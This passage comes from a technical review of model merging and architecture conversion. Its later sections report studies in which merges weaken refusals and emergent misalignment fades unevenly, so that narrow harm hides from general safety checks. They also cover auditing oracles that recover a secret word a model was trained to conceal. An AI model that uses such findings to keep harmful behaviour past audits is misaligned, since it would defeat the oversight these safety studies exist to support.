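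The size of the weight changes may even be the main cause. The average squared change, which ignores disagreement, separated destructive from harmless merges about as well as interference did. When a destructive merge was compared with a harmless one, both measures ranked the destructive merge higher at least 98% of the time. Together with the success of simple shrinking, this suggests that the models in these merges had moved too far from their ancestor for any straight mixture to work. Large changes to the weights usually also produce large changes in the activations, so the two explanations may describe the same failure, one in the weights and the other in the activations.

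The studies also measure different failures. Cao and colleagues test whether a merged model keeps each specialist's skill, while Lee and colleagues test whether it remains as capable as the base. Most of the merges Lee and colleagues counted as harmless scored within a point of the base, so these merges could have lost most of what the specialists learned. Activation distance may better predict lost skills, and the size of the changes may better predict general breakdown.

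Zhou and colleagues come closest to comparing the explanations directly, because their 28 measures cover both weights and activations. Removing the five basic comparisons of task vectors barely affected their predictions. Removing the activation measures had no effect for one CLIP model and a moderate effect for the other. These results don't favour either explanation, and gradients were better predictors than weights or activations. But gradients require labelled examples of each task, while Lee and colleagues' score needs only the weights and a few minutes on an ordinary processor.

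Researchers have not tested any predictor far beyond the conditions in which they found it. Zhou and colleagues tested theirs on new tasks, but only with image classification and two versions of CLIP. Rahamim and colleagues saw the same pattern in three language models and reported similar trends with full fine-tuning, but they did not forecast the results of particular merges. Cao and colleagues measured activation distance in pairs from one model and in four groups of eight. They also replaced the worst task in one group with tasks that their measure favoured. This cut the worst loss from 71% to under 20%, though removing the failed task would have helped anyway. Only Lee and colleagues made a series of forecasts before evaluation, on three families of language models. A low score failed to flag two of five collapses, so developers still have to test the merged model whatever the prediction,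 including for skills and safeguards that a general benchmark doesn't cover.

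## Replacing components inside a trained network

A merged model keeps the architecture of the models it was made from. A developer may instead want to change a trained model's architecture without training from scratch, for instance to give it a more efficient form of attention. One way is to remove a component, train a substitute to do the same job, and keep most of the other weights.

In *Exploring Diffusion Transformer Designs via Grafting*, Chandrasegaran, Poli and colleagues (2025) use "grafting" only for this kind of editing. The substitute is trained to imitate a trained network rather than taken from another one, and the rest of the model is inherited. They worked on diffusion transformers, which make an image by starting from random noise and removing it over many steps. Their main model, DiT-XL/2, generates 256 × 256 pixel images of ImageNet classes and has 28 layers, each with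 an attention operator and a feed-forward block.

### Imitate first, then fine-tune

Stage one trains each new operator separately. Write f for the old operator at some layer and g for its replacement, with weights θ. Both receive the same input z_t, an image with noise added up to step t, in the form in which it reaches that layer, together with its class c. The regression loss is

L(θ) = average of d(g(z_t, t, c), f(z_t, t, c))

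where d measures the distance between the two outputs. This is the direct matching used to fit stitching layers, except that g has to do the old operator's work instead of translating its results.

The choice of d matters because a few activations are far larger than the rest, especially in deep layers. Suppose g can output only one number, and f's outputs on five inputs are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 11. Squared error is lowest when g outputs the mean, 3, which is wrong on all five inputs. Absolute error is lowest when g outputs the median, 1, which matches f on four inputs and misses the fifth by 10.

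Chandrasegaran and colleagues compared these distances by replacing five of the 28 operators with untrained copies of the same design and applying stage one. They scored the images by FID, which compares the statistics of 50,000 generated images with those of real ones. Lower is better, and the intact model scores 2.27. For attention, absolute error gave 2.51 and squared error 2.58. For feed-forward blocks, squared error was better, with 2.33 against 2.83 for absolute error. The researchers attribute this to the feed-forward blocks having twice as many weights as attention, and so handling outliers better.

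Stage one used 8,000 images and took less than half an hour per operator on one H100 graphics processor, and all the operators can train at once. Stage two inserts the new operators and trains the whole network on its usual task, predicting the noise in an image. Most experiments used a tenth of ImageNet and ran for 50,000 steps in this stage, which took under ten hours on eight H100s and less than 1% of the compute of the original training.

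### Why small errors add up

Stage two seemed almost unnecessary in the five-operator test, but when Chandrasegaran and colleagues replaced all 28 attention operators with copies of the same design, stage one alone gave an FID of 16.78. The FID would have been about 3.6 if the damage had grown in proportion to the number of operators replaced.

A toy network shows one way this can happen. Suppose the residual stream is a single number that starts at 1, and each of 28 layers adds a tenth of its current value, so that it ends at 1.1²⁸ ≈ 14.4. If every replacement adds 0.11 of the stream instead of 0.10, the stream is 0.9% too large after one layer, 4.6% after five, and 29% after all 28, when it reaches 18.6. Errors in random directions would partly cancel. But real networks have a further problem, because stage one fits each operator to the inputs it would receive in the original model. In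 the finished hybrid, the operator in layer 20 receives a stream that 19 other replacements have already altered.

Stage two trains the operators on the inputs they receive inside the network. Fine-tuning on the 8,000 images from stage one lowered the FID only from 16.78 to 11.26, while fine-tuning on 5% of ImageNet lowered it to 2.70 and on 10% to 2.49. Stage two therefore needs far more data than stage one, which trains each operator to imitate the one it replaces.

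### What could be replaced, and how much of it

Chandrasegaran and colleagues then used the procedure to install different designs. The table gives the FID after both stages.

| Replacement | Half of the layers | Three quarters | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to nearby positions only | 2.67 | 3.09 | above 50 |
| Short convolution instead of attention (Hyena-X) | 2.74 | 3.69 | above 50 |
| Linear attention (Mamba-2) | 2.65 | 3.02 | above 50 |
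| Narrower feed-forward blocks | 2.53 | 2.61 | 2.66 |
| Wider feed-forward blocks | 2.38 | 2.37 | 2.42 |
| Convolution instead of feed-forward blocks | 2.64 | 3.26 | above 50 |

Replacing half of the attention operators with ones that need less compute reduces quality only slightly, but replacing all of them fails. Accumulated error doesn't fully explain the failures in the last column, since replacing every operator with one of the same design recovered to 2.49. The operators that need less compute handle long-range connections less well, and some layers have to provide those connections.

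Not all of the good hybrids, which score between 2.38 and 2.64, reduce computation. The 2.38 comes from wider feed-forward blocks, which increase computation and still don't beat the original model. Mamba-2 has the best score among the attention replacements, but its extra projections raise projection computation by 78% when half the layers use it. Narrower feed-forward blocks cut feed-forward computation by a quarter and worsen the score by 0.39.

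The best layers to replace were harder to predict. Chandrasegaran and colleagues found that in 15 of the 28 layers, more than half of the attention stays within 32 positions. These layers ought to be the easiest to replace with a local operator, but replacing the most local half of the layers gave an FID of 3.02, only slightly better than the 3.18 from replacing the least local half. Alternating old and new layers gave 2.74, perhaps because it leaves no long run of layers without full attention.

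### Half the depth, and a faster image generator

The procedure can also change how layers connect. Chandrasegaran and colleagues took each pair of consecutive layers in DiT-XL/2, gave both the same input, and merged their outputs with a linear projection. This turned 28 layers into 14 wider ones that started from the old weights. The new model ran twice as fast as the original and reached an FID of 2.77 after 230,000 training steps on a quarter of ImageNet. The original was trained for 7 million steps.

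They report that the restructured model beats others of similar depth. The next best, a pruned 14-layer version of the same model, scores 2.86 with 340 million weights. The restructured model has 712 million, so part of its advantage comes from size. They measured the speed-up with a batch of two images and expect it to shrink with larger batches.

PixArt-Σ is a harder case because it generates 2,048 × 2,048 pixel images from text. It handles 16,384 positions at once, and attention takes more than 62% of its generation time. Its training data aren't public, so Chandrasegaran and colleagues generated 12,000 images to train on, replaced 14 of the 28 attention operators with Hyena-X, and fine-tuned with a LoRA adapter. One pass through the network fell from 235 to 165 milliseconds, a speed-up of 1.43 times. The score on GenEval, which checks whether images match their prompts, fell from 49.75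 to 47.78. This is a relative drop of 4%, although the abstract reports less than 2%. The score for colours fell by more than six points, while the score for counting rose by two. Some images had visible errors, such as distorted hands or five doughnuts instead of the four in the prompt.

### Converting the attention of a language model

The case for replacing full attention is stronger in language models. The KV cache grows with every token, so long texts take more and more memory and time.

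Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a table S of fixed size. Each token has a key k and a value v, and a function φ transforms the keys and queries. The table changes by

S_t = S_{t−1} + v_t φ(k_t)ᵀ

and a query q reads out S_t φ(q). Leave out φ and suppose that one token stores the value 5 under the key (1, 0) and another stores 7 under (0, 1). Then S = (5, 7), and the query (1, 0) correctly returns 5. A third token stores 10 under (0.6, 0.8), which changes S to (11, 15). The same query now returns 11. Full attention would have kept the three pairs apart.

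Gated DeltaNet, a newer design, subtracts what the table holds under the new key before writing the new value, and also lets old entries fade. With full subtraction and no fading, the example gives S = (5.84, 8.12). The third value comes back as exactly 10 and the first as 5.84 instead of 5. The interference is much smaller, but a fixed-size table still can't hold everything in a long text, so most recent conversions are hybrids with a few full attention layers.

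Three projects from 2024 established the approach. Aviv Bick and colleagues trained Mamba layers to match a transformer's internal activations and then its predictions. Junxiong Wang and colleagues initialized Mamba layers with weights from the attention layers they replaced. LoLCATs, by Michael Zhang and colleagues, trained linear attention to imitate each attention layer, then used LoRA to correct the remaining errors.

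*Distill-then-Replace* (2026) and *Attention to Mamba* (2026) follow the same two-stage pattern. The first minimizes the mean squared difference between each old attention block and its linear counterpart, training all the blocks in parallel. The second converts attention to linear attention, then uses the result to initialize Mamba layers. But the old weights can't supply every setting a new layer needs. Gated DeltaNet, for example, has settings for fading, writing and output that ordinary attention lacks. In *Taylor-Calibrate*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that much of a converted model's training can go toward repairing a poor initialization. They estimate the missing settings from the original model's attention patterns, and call conversion "still brittle".

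### Jet-Nemotron: which layers have to stay

*Jet-Nemotron* (Gu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) focuses on choosing which layers should keep full attention. The researchers added a linear alternative alongside the full attention in every layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B and trained the network with a random choice between the two at each step. They then searched for the best layers in which to keep full attention. Retrieving information from a text depended mainly on two or three layers, and answering the MMLU exam questions depended mainly on a different set of two.

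Jet-Nemotron-2B keeps full attention in two layers for retrieval and uses sliding-window attention in two more for multiple-choice questions. The remaining layers use a new linear attention design. Gu and colleagues trained the model on 50 billion tokens with the feed-forward blocks frozen, then on 350 billion more with all weights trainable.

| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Jet-Nemotron-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second (64,000-token context) | 241 | 2,885 |
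| Cache size | 1,792 MB | 154 MB |
| MMLU | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| Mathematics, average of five tests | 38.4 | 49.6 |
| Retrieval, average of three tests | 72.4 | 74.2 |
| Long texts (LongBench) | 39.1 | 41.1 |

Jet-Nemotron's advertised speed-up of 47 times is relative to Qwen3-1.7B, a different model with a larger cache. Jet-Nemotron is 12 times faster than its own parent. It was also trained on 400 billion more tokens than its parent, including extra mathematics and code, so its accuracy gains don't show that the new architecture is better. Its average retrieval score rose because of a gain of 8.5 points on one of the three tests, while its scores on the other two fell slightly.

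Later work has made the search more efficient. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) selects layers using 20 million tokens, and *DASH* (2026) reports better long-context retrieval than the released Jet-Nemotron models. The mix of attention types also matters in image models. In *JetViT* (2026), a combination of linear and window attention found by search scored 66.4 at dividing images into regions, compared with 61.5 for linear attention alone, 65.1 for window attention alone, and 68.7 for full attention.

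### What conversion does to recall

Raje, Nayak and colleagues (2026) tested earlier conversions in *On-Policy Attention Linearization* by asking the models to retrieve facts hidden in texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens and to solve mathematics problems. The last two rows show models made with their own method, OPAL. Scores are percentages, with the original model first and the converted one second.

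| Converted model | Original | Hidden facts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRWKV6-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 100.0 / 0.1 | 49.0 / 10.6 |
| Llamba-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | 94.1 / 0.7 | 30.5 / 14.3 |
| Zebra-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 99.8 / 67.9 | 36.0 / 21.6 |
| HypeNet-5B | Qwen3-4B | 99.9 / 58.0 | 58.5 / 6.4 |
| OPAL-Qwen3 | Qwen3-4B, thinking mode | 99.9 / 100.0 | 81.1 / 67.6 |
| OPAL-MiMo | MiMo-7B-RL | 97.0 / 97.7 | 77.3 / 72.2 |

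The first two models have no full attention left and recall almost nothing. HypeNet keeps some full attention and finds a single hidden fact 88% to 96% of the time. It scores only 28% to 37% when there are several similar facts, as one would expect from the interference in the small table.

Raje and colleagues trace much of the damage to errors that accumulate from token to token rather than from layer to layer. Earlier methods trained the converted model on fixed text, but in use the model reads its own output, so one bad token changes the fixed-size table and therefore every later prediction. Some converted models repeated themselves or drifted into unrelated prose.

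OPAL keeps every fourth attention layer, 9 of 36, and replaces the others with Gated DeltaNet. It trains the converted model to match the original's activations, then its predictions on fixed text. In a third stage, the converted model writes its own continuations, the original scores every token, and training minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(converted, original) at each position. The continuations start at 512 tokens and grow to 32,000. Training uses about 3 billion tokens in total, two thirds of them in the third stage.

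A control supports their explanation and shows that the training text has to come from the converted model itself. After 400 million tokens of the third stage, the converted Qwen model solved 33.3% of AIME 2024 problems. It solved 17.1% after the same amount of training on fixed text, and 17.5% after training on text written by the original model.

I'm less convinced by the perfect recall, because the third stage includes synthetic retrieval tasks of 2,000 to 32,000 tokens, much like the test. OPAL-MiMo scores 24 points higher than its original on one kind of 32,000-token question and 9 points lower on another, which looks more like practice at particular tasks than like recovered recall. The mathematics scores are probably a fairer measure of what survives. OPAL-Qwen3 drops from 96.4% to 92.0% on MATH-500 but from 73.8% to 52.5% on AIME 2024, and it keeps 87% of the original's performance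 on a suite of commonsense questions. In return, the memory needed for a 128,000-token text falls to about a quarter.

A model can also lose recall after a successful conversion. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the effects of fine-tuning converted models on worked mathematical solutions. The models got better at mathematics, but HypeNet-9B's score on one hidden-fact test with 256,000 tokens fell from 67.2% to 9.4%.

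The proposed explanation is that each step of a solution depends mostly on the step before. Under that assumption, the training signal for attention between two tokens provably shrinks exponentially with the distance between them. Fine-tuning then shifts the query and key weights, which determine which tokens a layer attends to, to favour nearby text. A hybrid has few layers that can attend to distant text, so damage to them is especially harmful.

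The remedy is to copy weights, as described earlier, from a previous version of the same model. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues restored the query and key weights of the full attention layers to their values before fine-tuning and left the other weights unchanged. This raised HypeNet-5B's score on a 256,000-token test from 65.4% to 76.4%, and the model kept most of its gains in mathematics.

### Adding loops

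Conversion can also make a model deeper without adding layers, by running some of them repeatedly. As with stacking, the shared residual stream makes this possible. McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, divide a model into an opening section P, a looped block R and a closing section C. For an input x and r passes through the loop:

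e = P(x)

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1 to r

output = C(s_r)

The starting state s₀ is random noise. R begins with a new linear layer that combines the previous state with e, so the model can use the original text on every pass. Training varies r from batch to batch and gradually raises its average, which saves computation.

McLeish and colleagues kept the first four of TinyLlama's 22 layers as P, eight later ones as R and the last four as C, and dropped the other six. The resulting model has about 73% of TinyLlama's weights. When R runs 32 times, the model applies 4 + 8 × 32 + 4 = 264 layers.

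To repair the damage from dropping layers, McLeish and colleagues first trained the model on 26 billion tokens of educational web text, a phase they call healing. They then trained it on 26 billion tokens of mixed text and mathematics. The looped model scored 44.8% on MMLU with healing and 39.4% without it. The table compares the healed model with an unaltered TinyLlama trained on the same text.

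| Test | Looped, 1 pass | Looped, 32 passes | Unaltered TinyLlama |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 26.5 | 51.2 | 45.2 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.7 | 14.2 | 12.8 |
| MMLU | 36.2 | 44.8 | 44.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 31.6 | 37.7 | 36.5 |

The comparison is fairer than Jet-Nemotron's because both models had the same extra training. The gain on GSM8K is real, but the gain on MATH is doubtful because the unaltered model scored 14.4% when it skipped the first phase. In other runs, training only on mathematics slightly reduced scores on other subjects.

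The experiments used models of about 1 billion weights and contexts of 1,024 tokens, so they don't test long-range recall. The looped models also can't determine when to stop. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) contrasts them on this point with Ouro, a model family built with loops from the start. *LT2* (2026) combines the two kinds of conversion by replacing three quarters of the attention in a 1.4-billion-weight Ouro model with Gated DeltaNet.

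### Rare inputs and refusals

Nearly all of these measurements are averages over ordinary inputs, and so are the losses that train the replacements. An operator can have a low average error and still be badly wrong on a few inputs, like the operator that output 1 where the old one gave 11. Harmful requests that the model should refuse are one such rare case. If the training text contains few of them, imitation and fine-tuning do little to make the new operator handle them as the old one did.

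Apparently no one has published a test of whether a model refuses the same requests before and after this kind of conversion. The main results of Chandrasegaran, Gu, McLeish, Raje and their colleagues include no such test. The closest is TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. Jet-Nemotron-2B scores 47.8 on it, compared with 46.6 for its parent. The omission matters little for DiT-XL/2, which takes no text, or for the models of McLeish and colleagues, who started from base models without safety training. It matters more for Qwen3-4B, which had already been trained as an assistant before Raje and colleagues retrained all its weights on web text, code, mathematics, general instructions and retrieval tasks.

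Some indirect evidence suggests that refusals might survive conversion. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) copied weights from safety-trained models into their counterparts without safety training, using two pairs of models. Feed-forward weights transferred at least 2.7 times as much refusal as attention weights did, so a conversion that replaces only attention might leave most refusal behavior in place. But the feed-forward blocks would receive altered activations, and both Jet-Nemotron and OPAL then retrain those blocks too.

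Poorer recall could also weaken a converted model's safeguards, even if it still refuses short harmful requests. Remembering an instruction from the start of a long conversation, such as a rule never to reveal a customer's data, is much like finding a fact in a long text, which HypeNet-5B often fails to do when the text contains several similar facts. A useful test would give the original and converted models the same harmful requests, first alone and then tens of thousands of tokens after the rule that forbids them.

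## What happens to safety training when models are combined

Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests by fine-tuning it, so its refusals depend on weight changes like those behind any other skill. Averaging its weights with another model's can unintentionally weaken the refusals, and good scores in mathematics or coding won't reveal the loss.

### Merging with a parent that lacks safety training

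In a 2024 paper subtitled "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch", Hasan Hammoud and colleagues tested popular methods for merging language models and found that the merged model inherits an unsafe parent's unsafe behaviour along with its expertise. As a remedy, they generated examples of safe answers and used them when setting the merging coefficients, treating safety as one of the skills to preserve.

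A parent can weaken a merged model just by lacking safety training, as most base models do. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, mixed base models with their instruction-tuned versions to reduce the tuned versions' overconfidence. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, the base version of Gemma-3-12B was right 42.4% of the time, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 2 points on average. The tuned version was right 39.8% of the time, with a gap of 53 points. A mixture in which the tuned model's weights counted for 40% was right 44.3% of the time, more often than either parent, with a gap of 22 points. But it scored only 41% on an instruction-following test, compared with 77% for the tuned model.

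Hu and colleagues also ran two safety tests. ToxiGen contains hateful and harmless statements about groups of people, and a higher score is safer. WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions about knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks, so a lower score is safer.

| Tuned model's share of the mixture | Gemma-3-12B: ToxiGen | Gemma-3-12B: WMDP | Qwen2.5-7B: ToxiGen | Qwen2.5-7B: WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
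| 0% (base model) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 50% | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 70% | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 90% | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 100% | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

Moving a tenth of the way back towards the base model removes 28 of the 43 points that tuning had added to Gemma's ToxiGen score. Qwen's score falls by slightly more than tuning had raised it.

Part of this abruptness may come from the test. Gemma's base model and the three mixtures nearest to it all score exactly 43.2, which suggests they give the same answer to almost every question. Hu and colleagues describe ToxiGen as a measure of toxic generation, but in the standard version in the evaluation software they used, a model judges whether a statement is hateful. If they used that version, the scores measure how well a model recognises hateful statements rather than how often it writes them.

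### Is such a merge ever less safe than the base model?

Hu and colleagues argue that mixing a base model with its tuned version adds no new risk, because any mixture is at least as safe as the base model, which anyone can already download. Their results don't support this safety claim. Every Qwen mixture scores 1 to 2.5 points below the base model on ToxiGen, and every Gemma mixture scores 1 to 2.6 points above it on hazardous knowledge. These differences are small, and neighbouring mixtures are too similar to count as independent evidence.

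The paper's main finding is that mixtures can be more accurate than both of their parents, and this can extend to hazardous knowledge. Gemma's even mixture scores higher than both parents on MMLU-Pro and on WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge.

A base model follows instructions poorly, which also limits the harm it can do. Gemma's base model scores 19% on following instructions, while the mixture with 90% of the tuned model scores 76%. If that mixture has lost much of its safety training, it is more useful than the base model to someone who wants help with something harmful, even if it contains no more information. Neither safety test measured whether the mixture would refuse harmful requests.

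A company that replaces a tuned model with a mixture should compare the mixture with the tuned model, because that is what its users had before. Every mixture did worse than the tuned model on both tests. Hu and colleagues advise developers to run thorough safety tests before using a mixture.

### Refusing more and recognising less

Besides teaching a model to refuse, safety training may need to teach it to judge how dangerous a request is. Merging can destroy that judgment while leaving refusals in place. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-3-1B as a classifier that sorts medical prompts into four levels of harm, and another as a refuser that rejects jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. They then merged the two with equal weights, using several methods.

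| Model | Harm level correct | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Classifier | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refuser | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Plain averaging | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE followed by TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

The merged models refuse nearly as many jailbreaks as the refuser, but they identify the correct harm level less often than the 25% expected from random guessing. Scores this low suggest that they often give no valid label, as some of Cao and colleagues' collapsed merges seemed to do. The merged models also refuse 19% to 27% of harmless prompts, compared with 7% for the original model. Testing only on jailbreaks would not reveal either problem.

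Choudhary and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the length of the refuser's task vector, which was four to five times that of the classifier's in every layer. The refuser was trained on about 262,000 examples and the classifier on 9,000. The two task vectors were almost perpendicular, so they weren't pulling the weights in opposite directions.

To test this explanation, the researchers retrained the refuser on only 9,000 examples. Plain averaging then refused fewer jailbreaks (58.8%), but its accuracy on harm levels stayed at 10.5%. Only DARE followed by TIES improved much on harm levels, reaching 20.0%, while its refusals fell to 29.2%. Choudhary and colleagues take this as causal evidence that the size of the task vectors matters. The evidence is mixed at best, because three of the four methods they tried did not recover the classifier's skill. Rescaling the two task vectors to the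 same length would be a cleaner test, which they leave to later work. They also tested only one small model and one pair of skills, merged with equal weights.

### What an image encoder does to refusals

Attaching an image encoder to a language model can weaken refusals for two reasons that are easy to confuse. The model receives a new kind of input, and developers usually train the language model further when they add the encoder.

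In a system like LLaVA-1.5, a text-only request never passes through the image encoder or the projection. A frozen language model therefore answers it as before, and any loss of refusals on text-only requests must come from changes to the language model's weights. To isolate the effect of the image, one can give the same finished system a harmful request once as text alone and once with an image. The weights are the same both times, so any difference in the answers comes from the form of the request.

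Researchers have found evidence for both effects. In 2024, Yongshuo Zong and colleagues found harmful examples in the data developers used to train such systems, and reported that this training made language models forget some of their earlier safety training. Harmful examples can't be the whole explanation, because Seongyun Lee and colleagues later found that safety declined even when the training data were safe. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues had already found that fine-tuning text models on harmless data weakened their refusals.

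The most direct evidence that the image itself makes answers less safe comes from Yunhao Gou and colleagues in 2024. They had a system describe a harmful image in words, then answer from the description without the image. Its answers were safer, with no change to its weights. This is probably because the language model learned to refuse using text, and the vectors from an image are unlike the tokens it learned from.

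Cleaner training data would therefore solve only part of the problem, and freezing the language model would preserve safety only for text requests. Lee and colleagues recommend merging the image-trained model with a safety-tuned version of it. In their tests, this recovered safety with fewer unnecessary refusals than further safety training did. All these studies used systems from 2023 and 2024, so either effect may be larger or smaller in current systems.

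### What happens to misalignment in a merge

Bad behaviour can fade in a merge just as refusals can. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful data can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, asked whether this broader behaviour survives merging. (Luca Zhou also led the study of 190 pairs of image models described earlier.)

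Zhou and Rodolà used four LoRA adapters that other researchers had made to study the effect. Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B each had one adapter trained on bad medical advice and one trained on risky financial advice. They measured narrow harm with questions on the adapter's subject and broad misalignment with general questions. The two sets of questions match closely. For example, a general question about making a quick buck has a counterpart in which a doctor asks it. A language model judged the answers, and only coherent ones counted.

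They then mixed each adapter with a partner:

merged change = (1 − λ) × misaligned adapter + λ × partner

They rescaled the partner to match the medical adapter's size in every module, so λ is the partner's share. The table shows how much of the medical adapter's broad misalignment remained. When the partner was also misaligned, 100% is the weighted average of the two adapters' own rates.

| Model | Partner | λ = 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
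|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Misaligned | 89% | 91% | 83% | 96% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Benign | 78% | 62% | 37% | 10% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Misaligned | 92% | 86% | 88% | 83% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Benign | 77% | 45% | 19% | 5% | 1% |

Every mixture of two misaligned adapters retained 83% to 96% of their broad misalignment. When a misaligned adapter was mixed with a benign one at equal weights, almost none of the misalignment remained.

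A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose an adapter's changes have three parts, which produce bad medical advice, bad financial advice and bad behaviour in general. The medical adapter is (1, 0, 1) and the financial one is (0, 1, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5, 1), which keeps the general part at full strength. Averaging the medical adapter with a benign one that is zero in all three parts gives (0.5, 0, 0.5), which halves the general part. Real weights don't divide so neatly, but Anna Soligo and colleagues found in 2025 that different misaligned adapters shift a model's activations in much the same direction, which fits the idea of a shared general part. Halving the change leaves only 1% of the behaviour, so the behaviour evidently falls much faster than the change in the weights, and the example doesn't explain why.

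These results are consistent with the finding of Hammoud and colleagues that one unsafe model makes the merged model unsafe, because merging weakens whatever only one parent has. Refusals and misalignment both fade when the other parent lacks them. This rule has exceptions when one parent's changes are much larger, as the refusing model's were in the experiment of Choudhary and colleagues.

Zhou and Rodolà equalised the sizes to remove this complication, but people who merge adapters usually don't. When Zhou and Rodolà repeated the test without rescaling, a partner trained for retrieval eliminated both kinds of harm with a share of only 10%. This partner had a strong safety effect of its own. A mathematics adapter gave results like those of the main experiment.

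### Why the merged model can look safer than it is

When an adapter was combined with a benign partner, its broad misalignment faded before its narrow harm. When the partner's share was 40%, the Qwen medical adapter kept 10% of its broad misalignment and 37% of its narrow harm. Zhou and Rodolà compared the two in 28 settings (four adapters at seven shares). Narrow harm persisted significantly more in 22 of them, and broad misalignment in none. Adding two more partners on Llama brought the count to 44 of 56, again with no reversals.

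Suppose the original adapter gives bad answers to 40% of general questions and 60% of medical ones, and merging lowers these rates to 4% and about 22%. More than a third of the bad medical answers remain, but bad answers to general questions, the usual warning sign, become rare. Someone who tests the merged model with 20 general questions has a 44% chance of seeing no bad answers. Twenty medical questions would almost certainly expose the problem, but the tester would have to know to ask about medicine.

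The merging method can make this worse. With a 30% share for the benign partner, plain averaging kept 34% of the Qwen medical adapter's broad misalignment and 50% of its narrow harm, while TIES kept 8% and 30%. TIES removed more of both, but a general check would be even less likely to detect what was left.

The danger is greatest at intermediate shares. At equal weights, both kinds of harm were close to zero, so there was little harm for a check to miss.

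To find out why narrow harm lasts longer, Zhou and Rodolà deleted parts of each adapter without adding another adapter. Keeping a random 60% of the weight changes left about 30% of the narrow harm on Qwen and 20% on Llama, but never more than about 10% of the broad misalignment. Keeping the largest quarter of the changes preserved most of both behaviours on Qwen, while keeping a random quarter preserved neither. Both behaviours therefore depend mainly on the large changes, but narrow harm can persist when more of them are removed, so Zhou and Rodolà describe it as more redundant.

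The results of an audit of one adapter apply to the merged model only if the other components share the behaviour the audit tested for. Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints* that components that pass safety tests separately can still produce an unsafe model when merged.

It is unknown how far the result extends beyond adapters. Full fine-tuning can also change the embeddings, normalization and output layer, which these adapters do not, and broad and narrow harm might then fade in a different order. The adapters were also deliberately trained on bad advice, and harm that a developer introduces by accident may be weaker or more scattered. The measurements look fairly sound. A second judge model agreed well with the first, and a person who rated 62 answers agreed with it on 90% of them. But each set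 had only eight questions, and Zhou and Rodolà wrote the financial ones themselves.

### An auditing skill that no merge recreated

Merging may also fail as a way to build the tools that people use to check models. Zhou and Rodolà tested activation oracles, adapters that let a model answer questions about another model's activations, much as LatentQA does. One oracle had trained on classifying activations, another on answering questions about a model's hidden instructions, and a third on both tasks. In the test, the oracles had to recover a secret word that another model had learned to conceal, a task none of them had practised.

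On Qwen3-8B, the jointly trained oracle succeeded at auditing 23.7% of the time, and neither single-task oracle exceeded 9.5%. Merges of the two single-task oracles scored between 6.2% and 12.6%. The best merge kept only 53% of the joint oracle's auditing performance, but 84% of its classification performance.

Write J for the joint oracle's weight changes, and C and Q for those of the two single-task oracles. Zhou and Rodolà looked for the coefficients α and β that minimize

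‖J − αC − βQ‖²

Suppose C is (1, 0, 0), Q is (0, 1, 0) and J is (0.6, 0.6, 1). The best fit to J is 0.6C + 0.6Q, or (0.6, 0.6, 0). This accounts for 0.72 of J's squared length of 1.72, or 42%, and no choice of coefficients can produce J's third number. In the real oracles, the best fit accounted for 37% on Qwen3-8B and 30% on Gemma-2-9B. Using separate coefficients for every module added only 3 percentage points to each figure.

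When Zhou and Rodolà gradually added the part outside the fit back to the Qwen fit, accuracy rose steadily from 9.7% to 23.7%. That part alone scored zero. Joint training had evidently made changes that neither single-task run contained, so a developer who wants this kind of oversight skill may have to train for it directly. The evidence covers only one family of oracles and one kind of secret.

### Limiting the damage while merging

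One approach to repair is to constrain the merge from the start. AlignMerge, the method of Roy and colleagues, begins with an instruction-tuned model and looks for the change δ to its weights that minimizes

Σ wₖ‖δ − Δₖ‖² + a‖Pδ‖² + b × max(0, A_min − A)²

Here Δₖ is the change that made specialist k. The first term keeps the merge close to the specialists. The second penalises movement along the directions in weight space, selected by P, that most affect the model's answers to safety prompts. The third applies only when A, a measure of how cleanly the model's activations separate safe from unsafe behaviour, falls below the minimum A_min. w, a and b balance the terms, and the distances count a weight more heavily if the model's predictions are sensitive to it.

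Suppose the specialists' average change is (1, 1) and only the first direction affects safety. If the penalty for a change of δ₁ in that direction is 4δ₁², the method minimizes (δ₁ − 1)² + 4δ₁², which gives δ₁ = 0.2. The merged change is (0.2, 1), which keeps all of the task skill in the second direction.

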